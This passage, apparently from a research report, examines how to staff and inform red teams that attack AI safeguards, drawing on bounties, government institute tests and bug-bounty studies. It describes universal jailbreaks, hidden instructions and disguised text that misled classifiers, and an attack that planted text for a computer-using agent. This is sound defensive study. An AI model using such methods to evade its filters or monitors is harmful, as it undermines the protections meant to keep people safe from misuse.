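Workers received base pay plus a share of a bounty. The bounty for each combination was $30 per assigned worker, so a typical group of 17 competed for $510, which Guo and colleagues split among those who succeeded. Successful workers earned more when fewer others succeeded, which encouraged workers to persist with hard targets and gave them a reason to keep their methods to themselves.

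| Target | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Success per task | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 271 | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| Retrained model | 265 | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| Retrained model with monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The fall from 36.2 to 11.7 per cent is far too large to be chance, and since the workers came from the same pool, the target must account for most of it. Workers also made more attempts against the retrained model, so the difference per attempt is even larger. The monitor's effect is less certain. Successes fell from about 31 to 19 with the monitor, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time.

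Guo and colleagues had trained the model on the same types of task that the workers attacked, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. The attacks were also aimed more at making the model break its instructions than at extracting dangerous knowledge, and the exercise measured success rates but did not count jailbreak families. The main lesson for comparing teams is still that a modest change to a model can affect results more than a large difference between its attackers.

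### How long government experts take

The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The time an expert needed to find one for requests about biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours.

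Those figures fit the two models Davies compared in his talk. If they are the same pair, the attack that broke the first model was already public, so part of the increase may reflect the difference between applying a known method and developing a new one. A developer could get a large improvement on this measure by blocking one popular jailbreak.

More recent tests of OpenAI's models have focused on cyberattacks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how well the final version worked.

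OpenAI says in its safety report for *GPT-5.6* that it tested the model's safeguards more intensively than those of any earlier release. Expert staff and external testers looked for gaps, and OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on A100 graphics chips, equivalent to running one chip for about 80 years.

The institute still found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent, which summarises the same safety report. OpenAI reproduced and fixed the specific attacks, but the institute expected further red teaming to uncover similar ones. If each round followed a repair, the experts were finding new attacks, or at least new variants of old ones, as fast as OpenAI fixed them.

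FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its candidate jailbreaks were fixed in advance, while the institute's experts could adapt their attacks to the model's responses. That difference probably matters, but the institute may simply have had an easier target, because FAR.AI tested the released model after OpenAI had repaired the weaknesses that the institute reported.

The institute's times also come from people who do this work repeatedly. Someone who has jailbroken a company's last three models knows how its safeguards tend to fail and may already have a collection of private attacks. Another expert team starting from scratch could therefore take much longer than the six hours this team needed for GPT-5.5.

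### DEF CON and Gray Swan

Competitions attract people a developer would be unlikely to hire. In 2024, the organisers of a challenge at DEF CON, a large hacker convention, asked participants to find flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. A researcher at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, won the prize for the best single submission and wrote an account of it.

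The researcher earned a first bounty with an ordinary jailbreak. On the second day, the organisers introduced a higher bounty tier for flaws that contradicted or were missing from the model's published description. Participants had to support these with statistics from hundreds of samples. The winner realised that the description did not mention legal advice and asked the model about laws that did not exist, which it confidently summarised. The organisers then added a warning to the description.

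The winning entry depended little on skill at getting past safeguards. The researcher credits understanding what the organisers meant by a flaw, knowing in general how language models fail, and recognising which failures could hurt people. A lawyer might have spotted the problem sooner, and the researcher concludes that AI safety tests will need subject experts. If the competition had paid only for jailbreaks, it would have rewarded the first entry but would not have received the second.

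The judges had trouble grading answers in Japanese and Korean, so they required submissions to be in English. This was reasonable for a weekend event, but it excluded attacks in other languages, an area where the first bounty had shown the safeguards to be weak.

Gray Swan, a company that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, runs a permanent competition called the Arena. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that its community's chat channel grew to about 15,000 members. In the first contest, in September 2024, participants broke some open models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours to break, but participants usually succeeded within about a day.

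The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people can do the work today because the targets are now agents that browse the web and use software. Attackers may have to plant text on a website for an agent to read, which takes more technical knowledge than arguing with a chatbot. Fredrikson still thinks an undergraduate in a non-technical subject could become fairly competent without years of experience. He has a commercial interest in saying so, since the Arena depends on new recruits.

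For its relaunch in October 2026, Gray Swan offered $300,000 in prizes, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. It also runs private contests, sometimes on models without safeguards, for vetted participants who sign non-disclosure agreements. The company also recruits from its public Arena, where top performers can be invited into the smaller expert group that works on paid tests.

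### Do a few people make most of the finds?

In Anthropic's 2022 exercise, about 15 per cent of the workers wrote 80 per cent of the attacks. In Anthropic's public demonstration, four of the 339 participants, just over 1 per cent, cleared every level. A developer might conclude that a few gifted people make nearly all the discoveries and that the others are unnecessary.

The demonstration does not support that conclusion. Four successes could have gone to at most four of the 339 participants, so they would have looked concentrated even if everyone had been equally able. The 2022 figure counts attacks, and some of the busiest workers may have repeated their own.

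Repeated success is better evidence of individual ability. Ganguli and colleagues were able to estimate ability for many of the 2022 workers, who had each made enough attempts, and found real differences between them. A contest with several rounds could look for such differences by checking whether the leaders in one round also lead in the next. If they do, the developer has found people worth hiring, unless they all rely on the same trick.

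Applications may be a poor way to find such people in advance. A recruiter looking for computer scientists would have overlooked the Melbourne lawyer. Sharma and colleagues had skill scores from applications and records of who got furthest, so they could have tested whether the scores predicted progress. If they didn't, an open contest would be a better way to select people than an application form.

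### Are small expert teams better?

The recorded times seem to favour experts by a factor of roughly 500. Anthropic's public demonstration produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, while Davies's team needed a little over seven hours for the better defended of his two models.

Much of the gap arises because the two figures cover different hours. The 3,700 hours include time spent by everyone who tried and failed, whereas the institute's figure covers only the work that led to a success. The four people or teams who found universal jailbreaks for the rebuilt version of Anthropic's earlier classifiers estimated that they had spent an average of 27 hours each. That is about four times the institute's figure, though for a different target. The person who broke the next version reported spending 100 hours.

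A fair figure for the crowd lies in between, because the 27 hours leave out the failed efforts that a developer had to attract to get four successes. Those failures matter less if the developer doesn't pay for them. Most participants earned nothing, so Anthropic's first bounty cost about $20 per hour of attacks and the demonstration about $15. Few attack specialists would work for that, so a developer with a fixed budget can buy many more hours from a crowd than from an expert team, though it also has to pay staff to read the reports.

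Expert teams usually have better working conditions too. Government testers can attack a model before its release, test it again after each fix, and use requests the developer supplies, whereas participants in the public demonstration had a week. But bounty hunters can also have advantages, as when Anthropic told them how the system was built and which of their answers had passed, which is more than an outside attacker would know.

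The targets also differed. The first bounty's participants faced filters that refused 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, and the government's experts mostly reported on models intended for release. OpenAI's experiment with 127 workers shows how much the target can matter, as retraining alone cut success to a third.

Team size may also matter apart from expertise. A small team's apparent skill might come partly from each member spending longer on the same target. Suppose that anyone needs 15 hours (an invented figure) to learn how a set of filters reacts before they have a realistic chance of breaking it. If each of the 183 participants in the first bounty worked for the average of 26 hours, they would have spent 2,745 of their 4,720 hours learning the same things. Three equally talented people working the same total hours would have spent only 45 on this.

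A crowd is more likely to include someone with an unusual idea, like the Melbourne lawyer, but each member has to learn the same things. Whether the variety is worth the repetition depends on how long the learning takes. On an early chatbot it took minutes, so thousands of amateurs could contribute. On an agent with several layers of filters it may take weeks, and most of the crowd would leave before they became useful. Fredrikson's remark that fewer people are now able to do the work suggests that small teams are gaining the advantage.

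The results on the two-stage filter remain the best evidence that experts can find what a crowd misses, because both groups attacked the same system. They justify paying for an expert team even after a large bounty has found nothing, if the developer wants to know whether a universal jailbreak exists. They do not show that experts would find more jailbreak families. The bounties counted successful attacks and the institute reported the time to a universal jailbreak, and neither measure shows how many different weaknesses the attackers exploited. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes only two broad classes of attack on the earlier design, and its 13 high-risk vulnerabilities could belong to two families or to ten.

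## Whether changing the team's members helps

Small expert teams seem to benefit when their members spend many hours on one target, but the members may also run out of ideas. A developer with a standing team has to decide when to replace people or move them to another model. That depends mostly on how a person's discovery rate changes with time on the target, and the closest available measurements come from people who hunt for ordinary software bugs.

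### The arguments

Newcomers may try attacks that the current members never thought of. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021) offers some support from software, where outside bug hunters report significantly different issues from internal teams. But outsiders differ from insiders in more than length of service, so the insiders may have missed those issues even in their first week.

Long-serving members may also come to share the defenders' assumptions. Suppose a tester at the bakery chain reports five times that the chatbot names the chain's flour supplier, and each time the engineers close the report as harmless. She sensibly stops looking for such answers. Her replacement once worked for a rival bakery and knows that this supplier sells only one unusual kind of flour, so the name reveals an ingredient. The Defense Science Board warned of a similar problem, that a bureaucracy could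 "capture" its red team.

A third argument for rotation is that harmful material wears people down, which may reduce their output as well as hurt them.

On the other hand, a newcomer has to learn how the target reacts before finding anything, and a departing member takes away unwritten knowledge, such as which near misses were worth another try. Rotation also increases the number of people who have seen dangerous material, and former members still remember it. Suppose that each person who has seen it has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year (an invented figure). In a team of ten, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10 per cent. After three complete changes of membership, forty people have seen the material, and the chance is about 33 per cent.

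### An illustration over 40 hours

In a hypothetical example, a developer can pay for 40 hours of attacks on one model. It can keep the same person throughout or replace them at hour 20. The replacement needs five hours to get started and then performs as well as the first person did when new.

| How a member's rate changes | Families found if the member stays | Families found with a replacement at hour 20 |
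|---|---|---|
| 0.10 an hour for 20 hours, then 0.02 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 0.02 an hour for 20 hours, then 0.10 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

In the first row, the member finds 2.0 families in the first half and 0.4 in the second, while a replacement would find 1.5 in the 15 hours left after getting started. In the second row, the developer dismisses the first member just as the work begins to produce results, and the replacement spends the remaining time learning. A member who stays finds the same total in both rows, so a developer that knew only this total could not tell which case it was in.

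Replacement is better by a wide margin in the first case. It remains better unless the newcomer needs more than 16 hours to get started or nearly three-quarters of the newcomer's finds repeat the first member's. Such repetition is likely if both people know the same tricks, as in the earlier model of overlapping attackers.

The first case also assumes that the member ran out of ideas. If instead the model had no easy weaknesses left, the newcomer would also find families at 0.02 an hour, and the total with a replacement would be 2.3, slightly worse than doing nothing. The two situations look identical to the developer, because in both a once-productive person stops reporting anything.

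A developer with two models to test can also have two members swap models halfway through. If both members tire after 20 hours, they find 7.0 families of jailbreaks between them when they swap, compared with 4.8 when each keeps the same model. Nobody new has to sign a confidentiality agreement, but each member learns the weaknesses of both models.

### What software bug bounties show

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) offers the strongest case for rotation. They studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a website where companies offer rewards for security bugs. By their fitted curve, a tenth find by the same hunter on the same programme is about 70 times rarer than a first. When they counted each hunter's finds across all programmes, tenth finds were only about 11 times rarer than first finds. They infer that each hunter has particular skills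 and habits of thought, runs out of bugs these can uncover on one programme, and then does better elsewhere.

Maillart and colleagues therefore advise companies to focus on recruiting people who have never taken part, rather than on keeping those who have already done well. They also question using a bounty to find permanent staff, as Uber did, because hunters who don't expect a job offer may lose interest.

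This inference is weaker than it looks, because the curve describes hunters as a group, not individuals. Most hunters stop after a few finds, so tenth finds would be rare even if nobody's rate of discovery fell. Another curve fitted to the same data seems to suggest the opposite. If it holds for small counts, hunters with three finds on a programme go on to a fourth about 52 per cent of the time, while those with eleven go on to a twelfth about 86 per cent. The hunters with eleven finds may be more skilled or persistent, so this isn't evidence of learning either.

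Maillart and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on how much time hunters spent. A hunter who stops reporting may have searched for another month without finding anything, or may have left the same day. Hunters have many reasons to leave. In the simplest model Maillart and colleagues used, each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month to each existing programme. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023) adds that hunters are often disappointed by how programmes respond to them.

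Other research on who finds flaws is compatible with either keeping a team's members or replacing them. Hata, Guo and Babar (2017), in *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs*, identified 2,504 contributors to 82 programmes. About 60 per cent had earned only one bounty, and the most active fifth had earned 64 per cent of all bounties. A company that kept only this most active fifth would have lost the findings behind the other 36 per cent of bounties, and one that kept replacing everyone might have lost many of the findings made by its regulars.

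Hata and colleagues also found two kinds of active hunter. Most moved among many programmes, but a smaller group concentrated on the Chromium and Mozilla browsers, where rewards are high. In a survey, the browser specialists usually said they took several days to find and report a bug, while the others said they took half a day at most. This would fit the second row of the table, where people benefit from staying with a hard target. However, only seven people answered the survey, and some of the specialists later explained that their computers searched around the clock while they worked a few hours a week.

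Huang, Siegel and colleagues, in *Diversity or Concentration*, studied 567 HackerOne hunters who had worked on more than one programme. Hunters with middling reputations concentrated on a few programmes, while those with the highest reputations spread their work more widely. The researchers suggest that hunters should begin narrowly and branch out later, but they compared different hunters at each level rather than following the same hunters over time. They also found that 90 per cent of submissions went to each hunter's top three programmes, but this figure partly reflects hunters active in only two or three programmes, who automatically score 100 per cent.

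*Vulnerability Detection is Just the Beginning* (2021) offers a hint that testers improve with practice. Students tested OpenMRS, a medical-records application, with five techniques, and found notably more vulnerabilities per hour with an exploratory manual technique than with the other four. But they used that technique at the end of the course, and several thought it had helped that by then they knew the application and more about security. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the technique from the effect of practice.

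The most informative evidence comes from Google's decision in July 2024 to raise its top reward for reported bugs from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) analysed 957 bugs that 487 people reported to Google in 2023 and 2024. After the increase, reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, and reports of bugs in the most sensitive products also increased. Google programmes with unchanged rewards showed no significant change.

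Wang and colleagues then separated veterans, who had reported to the programme before Google raised its payments, from newcomers. Veterans found more of the valuable bugs as soon as the payments rose, so a lack of ideas had not been their only limit. A manager who had judged them stale from their earlier output would have replaced people who could still find valuable bugs.

Newcomers contributed too. The number joining each month stayed roughly constant, but a small group of them was unusually productive in its first six months. None of that group had transferred from another Google programme, and Wang and colleagues suggest that some may have been skilled hunters from other companies. If so, they were experienced people working on an unfamiliar target. This is a reason for a red team to recruit experienced people from outside when it rotates its members, and not to expect much from newcomers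 just because they are new.

Wang and colleagues studied pay rather than rotation, had no record of hours, and can't rule out that something else changed in July 2024. But theirs is the only one of these studies to observe how veterans and newcomers responded to the same sudden change.

### From software bugs to jailbreaks

Comparisons can mislead even within software, and are more likely to mislead when extended to language models. Luna, Allodi and Cremonini (2019), in *Productivity and patterns of activity in bug bounty programs*, compared HackerOne with a closed programme for selected Google employees and warned that the people and the software differed too much for a general comparison of productivity.

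Once engineers fix an ordinary software bug, knowing about it is much less valuable, but repairs to a language model often block a particular attack and leave similar ones open. Government testers found this when they broke GPT-5.6 again in every round before its launch. A veteran who knows the previous attack has a head start on the next, which favours keeping people. But retraining can move a model's weak points, which makes some of the veteran's knowledge out of date and leaves a newcomer with less to catch up on.

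A bug bounty hunter who knows one company's payment system has to start almost from scratch on another's, whereas a jailbreak technique may work on several developers' models. Red teamers who change targets should therefore need less time to learn the new one. But they also bring the same techniques with them, so moving them between models may refresh a team less than moving hunters between programmes does.

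Bounty hunters and salaried red teamers also have different incentives. Most bounties pay only the first person to report a bug, so a hunter's record leaves out hours spent on bugs that someone else had already reported. A salaried red teamer can report a duplicate without losing money. Hunters also choose when to leave, usually for somewhere they expect to do better, while a manager who rotates staff on a schedule will sometimes move someone who was about to make a discovery.

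### Military doctrine

Armed forces have thought about stale thinking for longer than AI developers have, but their doctrine is based on experience and argument, not measurement. In 2016 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended red teams to commanders partly as "a check against complacency and surprise", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*. This implies that a red team fails at its job once its members have grown as complacent as the planners, but the passage gives no estimate of how long members can serve before that happens.

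Armed forces have ways to challenge their own thinking besides bringing in new people. After the surprise of the 1973 Yom Kippur War, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to challenge prevailing assumptions, as Majumdar and colleagues recount. This made dissent part of a job, so it no longer depended on new arrivals. In 2004 the US Army founded a school that taught planners to recognise their own biases, but it closed in 2021 with no designated successor, according to the defence website War on the Rocks. An AI developer could copy either idea without replacing anyone, for instance by asking one member each month to attack only what the team considers safe.

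The missile defence programme described earlier used new young engineers for each mission. It had no standing team to compare them with, so nobody knows whether the same engineers would have invented better countermeasures by their fifth mission.

### Wear and tear on red teamers

In the OpenAI paper, Ahmad and colleagues warn of lower productivity as well as psychological harm. Majumdar and colleagues repeat the warning but cite that paper for it, so the two count as one source. Neither paper measures the harm. The Korean study of students who attacked a stereotype about themselves measured distress before and after a single 45-minute session.

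Whether rotating members would help depends on how harm builds up over time, which a single session can't show. If most of the distress comes in the first few hours and people then get used to the work, replacing them often would put more people through the worst part. If distress accumulates over months, shorter terms would protect people. If it grows in proportion to hours worked, rotation would spread the same total harm across more people. That may still be worth doing, because a little distress is easier to recover from than a lot.

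Some protections avoid this uncertainty. Besides the mental health support and breaks already mentioned, Ahmad and colleagues suggest that automated methods could reduce the time people spend reviewing unpleasant material. A manager could also move someone from violent content to testing a filter against computer viruses. With each of these measures, the team loses less knowledge than it would if the person left.

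### The records that would settle it

OpenAI's account of its external red teaming does not include a rotation schedule or break down findings by how long members had served. The company promises new perspectives in later campaigns, but that promise is not evidence of what new members find.

Some developers probably hold most of the records needed to test whether changing a team's members helps. Anthropic could use the usage logs from its first bounty to plot successful jailbreaks against each participant's estimated hours on the target. To inform staffing, the records would need to include hours that produced no jailbreaks, the version of the model, the jailbreak family behind each success, and the person's earlier experience with the developer's other models. They should also include why people left, to distinguish members who resigned from exhaustion from those who moved to better jobs.

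Even complete records would be misleading if the people who stay are those who are still finding things, because veterans would look productive only because the others had left. A developer can avoid this by choosing at random who moves. For example, it could put pairs of red teamers on two comparable models for 20 hours, randomly choose half the pairs to swap models, and then count the jailbreak families each person finds in the next 20 hours that are new to that model. Both groups would contain the same kinds of people with the same total experience. If the models had run out of easy weaknesses, those who swapped would find as little as those who stayed.

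At the rates in the first row of the table, those who stayed would find an average of 0.4 families in the second half, and those who swapped would find 1.5. If finds occur at random at those rates, an experiment with about 13 people in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference and would take roughly 1,000 hours in total. If a member's rate fell only to 0.05 an hour, the experiment would need about 79 people in each group and 6,300 hours, which is more time than participants are thought to have spent on Anthropic's first bounty.

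## What defenders tell the red team, and what they do with its findings

The same red team can get different results depending on what defenders tell it about the target. Defenders can choose how much to reveal about the safeguards and whether to tell an attacker that an attempt almost worked.

A round of testing usually has eight steps. Defenders brief the red team and give it access to a version of the model. The red team attacks the model, gets some feedback on its attempts and reports what it found. The defenders then triage the reports, which means sorting them by seriousness and cause. They repair the weaknesses and test the model again. The retest often begins the next round.

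The information defenders share at each step can speed up discovery, steer it, or both. Suppose the bakery chain's engineers tell a tester that a filter blocks any reply that lists quantities. She saves a day working this out, but she may then spend the whole week on the filter and never ask about oven temperatures, which are unprotected. If the engineers also show her the filter's score for each reply, she can see which rewordings bring her closer to success. If they explain how they repaired the leak she reported, she can look for gaps in the repair, though a thief would not have that explanation.

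### The briefing

According to Ahmad and colleagues, a briefing can cover the model's known abilities and limits, its safeguards, the most important risks, how to use the testing interface and how to record results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind. A tester who knows that the developer has a lone novice in mind will probably skip attacks that need months of programming.

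In their 2026 study of instructions, Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. They identified 13 ways the exercises differed, including how long the instructions were, how precisely the instructions named a risk, and whether they gave examples or defined harm. Some instructions were a single sentence and others ran to more than 500 words. Instructions for people often included rules about what not to do, while those for attacking models often told them to ignore ethical limits.

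The researchers then experimented with five briefs written for human testers, from Anthropic, Meta, Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and KAIST, a South Korean university. A language model rewrote each brief for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) and at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets of instructions. The least detailed version named only the kind of harm, the next named a subcategory such as loss of life, and the most detailed added one specific example.

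A single attacking model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them with a standard automated method. Feffer and colleagues sent every attack to five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks, and 20,812 gave usable results. Another model judged whether each attack succeeded.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail about the risk | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
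| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

Averaged over the three kinds of harm, the least and most detailed instructions both succeeded more often than those in between, but the pattern varied by harm. For autonomy and physical harm, success fell steadily as the instructions became more specific. The most detailed instructions did best only for psychological harm, where they succeeded 22.7 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent for the least detailed and 16.0 per cent for those in between. A broad description of the risk was therefore the best or second-best choice for each kind of harm. Against GLM-5.2, one of the better-protected targets, more specific instructions about physical harm cut the success rate from about 14 to 5 per cent. Feffer and colleagues think the explicit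 requests triggered refusals.

The results for examples and definitions are less certain, because the researchers did not add or remove either one. They compared the five original briefs according to whether each already had examples or definitions, and those briefs also differed in other ways, as Feffer and colleagues acknowledge.

They conclude that the choice of instructions matters nearly as much as the choice of target model. But they count the choice of which harm to pursue as part of the instructions, and that choice concerns the subject of the test more than its wording. In their statistical model, the level of detail, length, examples and definitions together explain only about 6 per cent of the variation in results.

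The attackers were also models, so any effect on human teams is an inference. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a definition of harm may set off a safety refusal in the attacking model. Their model did refuse to write attacks when they let it reason first, so they turned its reasoning off. A person has no refusal training and might use the definition to work out what will count as a success. The main results held when a leading commercial model wrote the attacks, but that does not show they hold for people.

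Examples could help people succeed while making their attacks less varied. For instance, most of the experts in Yu and colleagues' experiment adapted jailbreaks they had already seen. Feffer and colleagues measured success rates but did not count jailbreak families, so their experiment can't show whether examples reduce variety. A developer could easily test this by giving examples to a random half of its human testers and counting the families each half finds.

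### Four levels of access

Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four versions of a model that a developer might give to a red team.

| Version | What testing it can show | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased, without safeguards | What the model can do before anything restrains it | Hard to use, and unlike the product in both safety and ability |
| Unreleased, with some safeguards | Whether the model's own refusals hold | Lacks the outer layers |
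| Unreleased, with safeguards in the model and around it | Whether the filters hold too | May lack account monitoring and bans |
| Released product | How all the safeguards work together | Users already have access when the red team finds a weakness |

Red team findings from the first version of a model can influence how the developer trains it and which safeguards it builds, but later training may make them obsolete. Testing the released product ensures that the findings are relevant, but criminals may have already discovered the same flaws.

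A red team can also benefit from having several versions of the system at once. With an unprotected model, it can see what a complete answer looks like and notice when a jailbreak has produced a worse one. It can also attack one layer at a time. If an attempt on the finished product fails, an outsider can't always tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked it, but a tester who can switch the filter off can quickly find out.

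Deeper access increases the number of people who could leak trade secrets or dangerous material, and takes up the developer's staff time. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, held workshops with specialists from government, civil society and AI companies to identify the risks of each kind of access and ways to reduce them.

### Feedback on attempts

Feedback can be as simple as telling a tester whether an attempt passed. A filter score gives her more information. Suppose a filter blocks anything that scores above 50, and a tester's first two attempts score 90 and 70. If she sees only that both failed, she has no reason to prefer the second, but with the scores she can see that it came closer and keep working on it. She may also work on it for too long, because an unrelated idea that scores 95 at first looks worse, even if it would have led to a new jailbreak family.

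Defenders also have to decide how much to tell the red team about whether an extracted answer is correct. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) considers this as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. In its plan for a hypothetical developer, red teamers try to get a set of harmful requests answered, and the developer records how many each person has completed after each hour of work. Three of the paper's six authors work at the UK AI Security Institute.

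The most realistic of their three options is to keep the correct answers secret and penalise a red teamer heavily for submitting a wrong one, because a real novice who followed a wrong answer would also lose time. A more generous option is to let red teamers resubmit without penalty, perhaps once every five minutes, and tell them how each answer scored. Clymer and colleagues choose this for their main plan and say Anthropic used it in a bounty. The most generous option is to show red teamers the correct answers at the start, so they can spot the model's mistakes at once. The developer would then have to stop them from pasting the answer in and asking the model to repeat it.

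Developers also struggle to keep information from an experienced team. Someone who tested last year's model with the same questions already knows the answers, and developers who substitute harmless questions for dangerous ones may find that the answers are on the internet. Over time, a fixed team therefore moves closer to the most generous option, whether or not the developer intends it.

### Cooperation with the government institutes

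On 12 September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of working with the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both had told the government testers far more than a company would tell participants in a public bounty.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers about a year of tests on its Constitutional Classifiers. The company supplied early prototypes and models with protection ranging from none to full, so testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger defences. Testers also received design documents for the safeguards, a record of known vulnerabilities, lists of specific forbidden requests, and real-time classifier scores. The two sides were in contact daily during critical phases.

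The testers found hidden instructions that misled the classifiers, several ways of disguising harmful text, and more than one universal jailbreak. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses individually. In response to one universal jailbreak, it restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness, which in principle also blocks related jailbreaks. The company does not say how many weaknesses the testers found in total, how many hours they worked or how long the repairs took.

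Anthropic believes that the documents it gives testers let them focus on valuable areas instead of searching blindly. That is plausible, but the documents describe what Anthropic already knew about its system, so testers who follow them closely may overlook the same things as the people who wrote them.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two projects. In the first, the UK institute tested safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until after the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the institute prototype safeguards, models without some of their protections, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off account bans and, at times, other safeguards, so that the testers could examine one part of the system at a time.

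The teams met roughly once a week. The institute attacked, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute attacked again. It submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to retrain classifiers, change how it enforced its policies, and close gaps that had let harmful material through without any check. By the end, according to OpenAI, developing a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. A member of the public who set off that many would probably have lost their account before finishing.

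In the second project, the US centre examined ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. Its testers found two new security flaws that at first seemed useless because other protections blocked them. They later combined the flaws with an attack on the AI agent itself. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report. The case supports putting computer-security and AI specialists on the same team, since neither the security flaws nor the attack on the agent would have been enough alone.

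The one-day repair may not be typical. It addressed a single attack that relied partly on conventional software flaws, and OpenAI gives no repair times for the UK institute's reports on biological misuse.

The institutes' statements confirm the cooperation but add few details. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that both companies provided in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reports concrete security improvements. Both refer readers to the companies for further details, so OpenAI is the only source for the number of reports and the speed of the repair. Neither company had an uninformed team attack the same versions, so nobody can calculate how much faster the information made the testers. In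 May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced a partnership with Microsoft that also includes safeguard testing.

### From report to repair

OpenAI usually asks red teamers to record each finding in a fixed format. According to Ahmad and colleagues, a report typically contains the input, the model's reply, the kind of harm, and a severity rating with the reasons for it. The format makes findings easy to reuse, but because it is built for one input and one reply, it suits some weaknesses better than others. Ahmad and colleagues expect formats to change as conversations get longer and models use more tools.

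During triage, OpenAI's staff check whether an existing policy covers the behaviour that red teamers reported. If none does, they decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. Testers of GPT-4o, for example, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice when replying. OpenAI then built safeguards against this and a test to detect it.

OpenAI also turns some findings into automated tests that it can rerun on later models. For DALL-E 3, it had GPT-4 write many more inputs like the ones red teamers had used. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) argue that red teams' findings seldom end up in a lasting set of tests. They built a tool that adds each failure to a growing test set and reruns the set after every change. In a 16-person study, participants built larger test sets with it than with a simpler tool, but they were adjusting a chatbot's instructions,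 not repairing jailbreaks. Rerunning such a set can show that earlier repairs still work, but not that the model will resist new attacks.

Defenders may need very few examples of an attack to repair a defence. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave a defence one successful example of each of six attack strategies. They had a language model write about 1,000 imitations for each strategy, then used these to retrain an input filter. They averaged the results over three models, including GPT-4o.

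The retrained filter cut the success rate by 99.6 per cent for attacks using the same strategies and by 93.6 per cent for variants it had not seen. It refused only slightly more harmless requests than before, but Peng and colleagues caution that the increase may have been small partly because they had trained the filter on requests from the same collection.

The unseen variants were alterations of the six known strategies, such as an extra layer of disguise, rather than new jailbreak families. The researchers prepared them in advance, so no attacker studied the repaired filter and looked for a way round it. Even so, the result affects what defenders should ask of a red team. If one example is enough to block most of a family, a fiftieth example is worth much less than the first from another family. A developer that pays the same for both is likely to get a lot of repetition.

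### Attacking the repaired model

Researchers ran repeated rounds of attack and repair before chatbots became popular. In dynamic adversarial data collection, people write examples that a model gets wrong, researchers add them to its training data, and people then try to fool the retrained model. One early project used this approach to improve a filter for offensive language, and others, including Adversarial NLI and Dynabench, used it to build harder tests of language understanding.

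Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how much harder such retraining makes the attackers' job. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a filter to block story continuations in which a character gets hurt. Contractors tried to write injuries that it would miss, and could see the filter's score as they wrote. The researchers retrained the filter on three rounds of examples. People wrote the first by hand, a program paraphrased those to make the second, and people wrote the third with a tool that suggested which words to change.

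| Attackers | Average time per find, original filter | Average time per find, retrained filter |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Retraining cut the contractors' finds by about half, from 3.0 to 1.4 an hour without the tool and from 4.6 to 2.3 with it. Tiredness probably doesn't explain the drop, because finds also slowed in a larger comparison of four versions of the filter, in which Ziegler and colleagues randomly assigned contractors to a version each day without telling them which it was.

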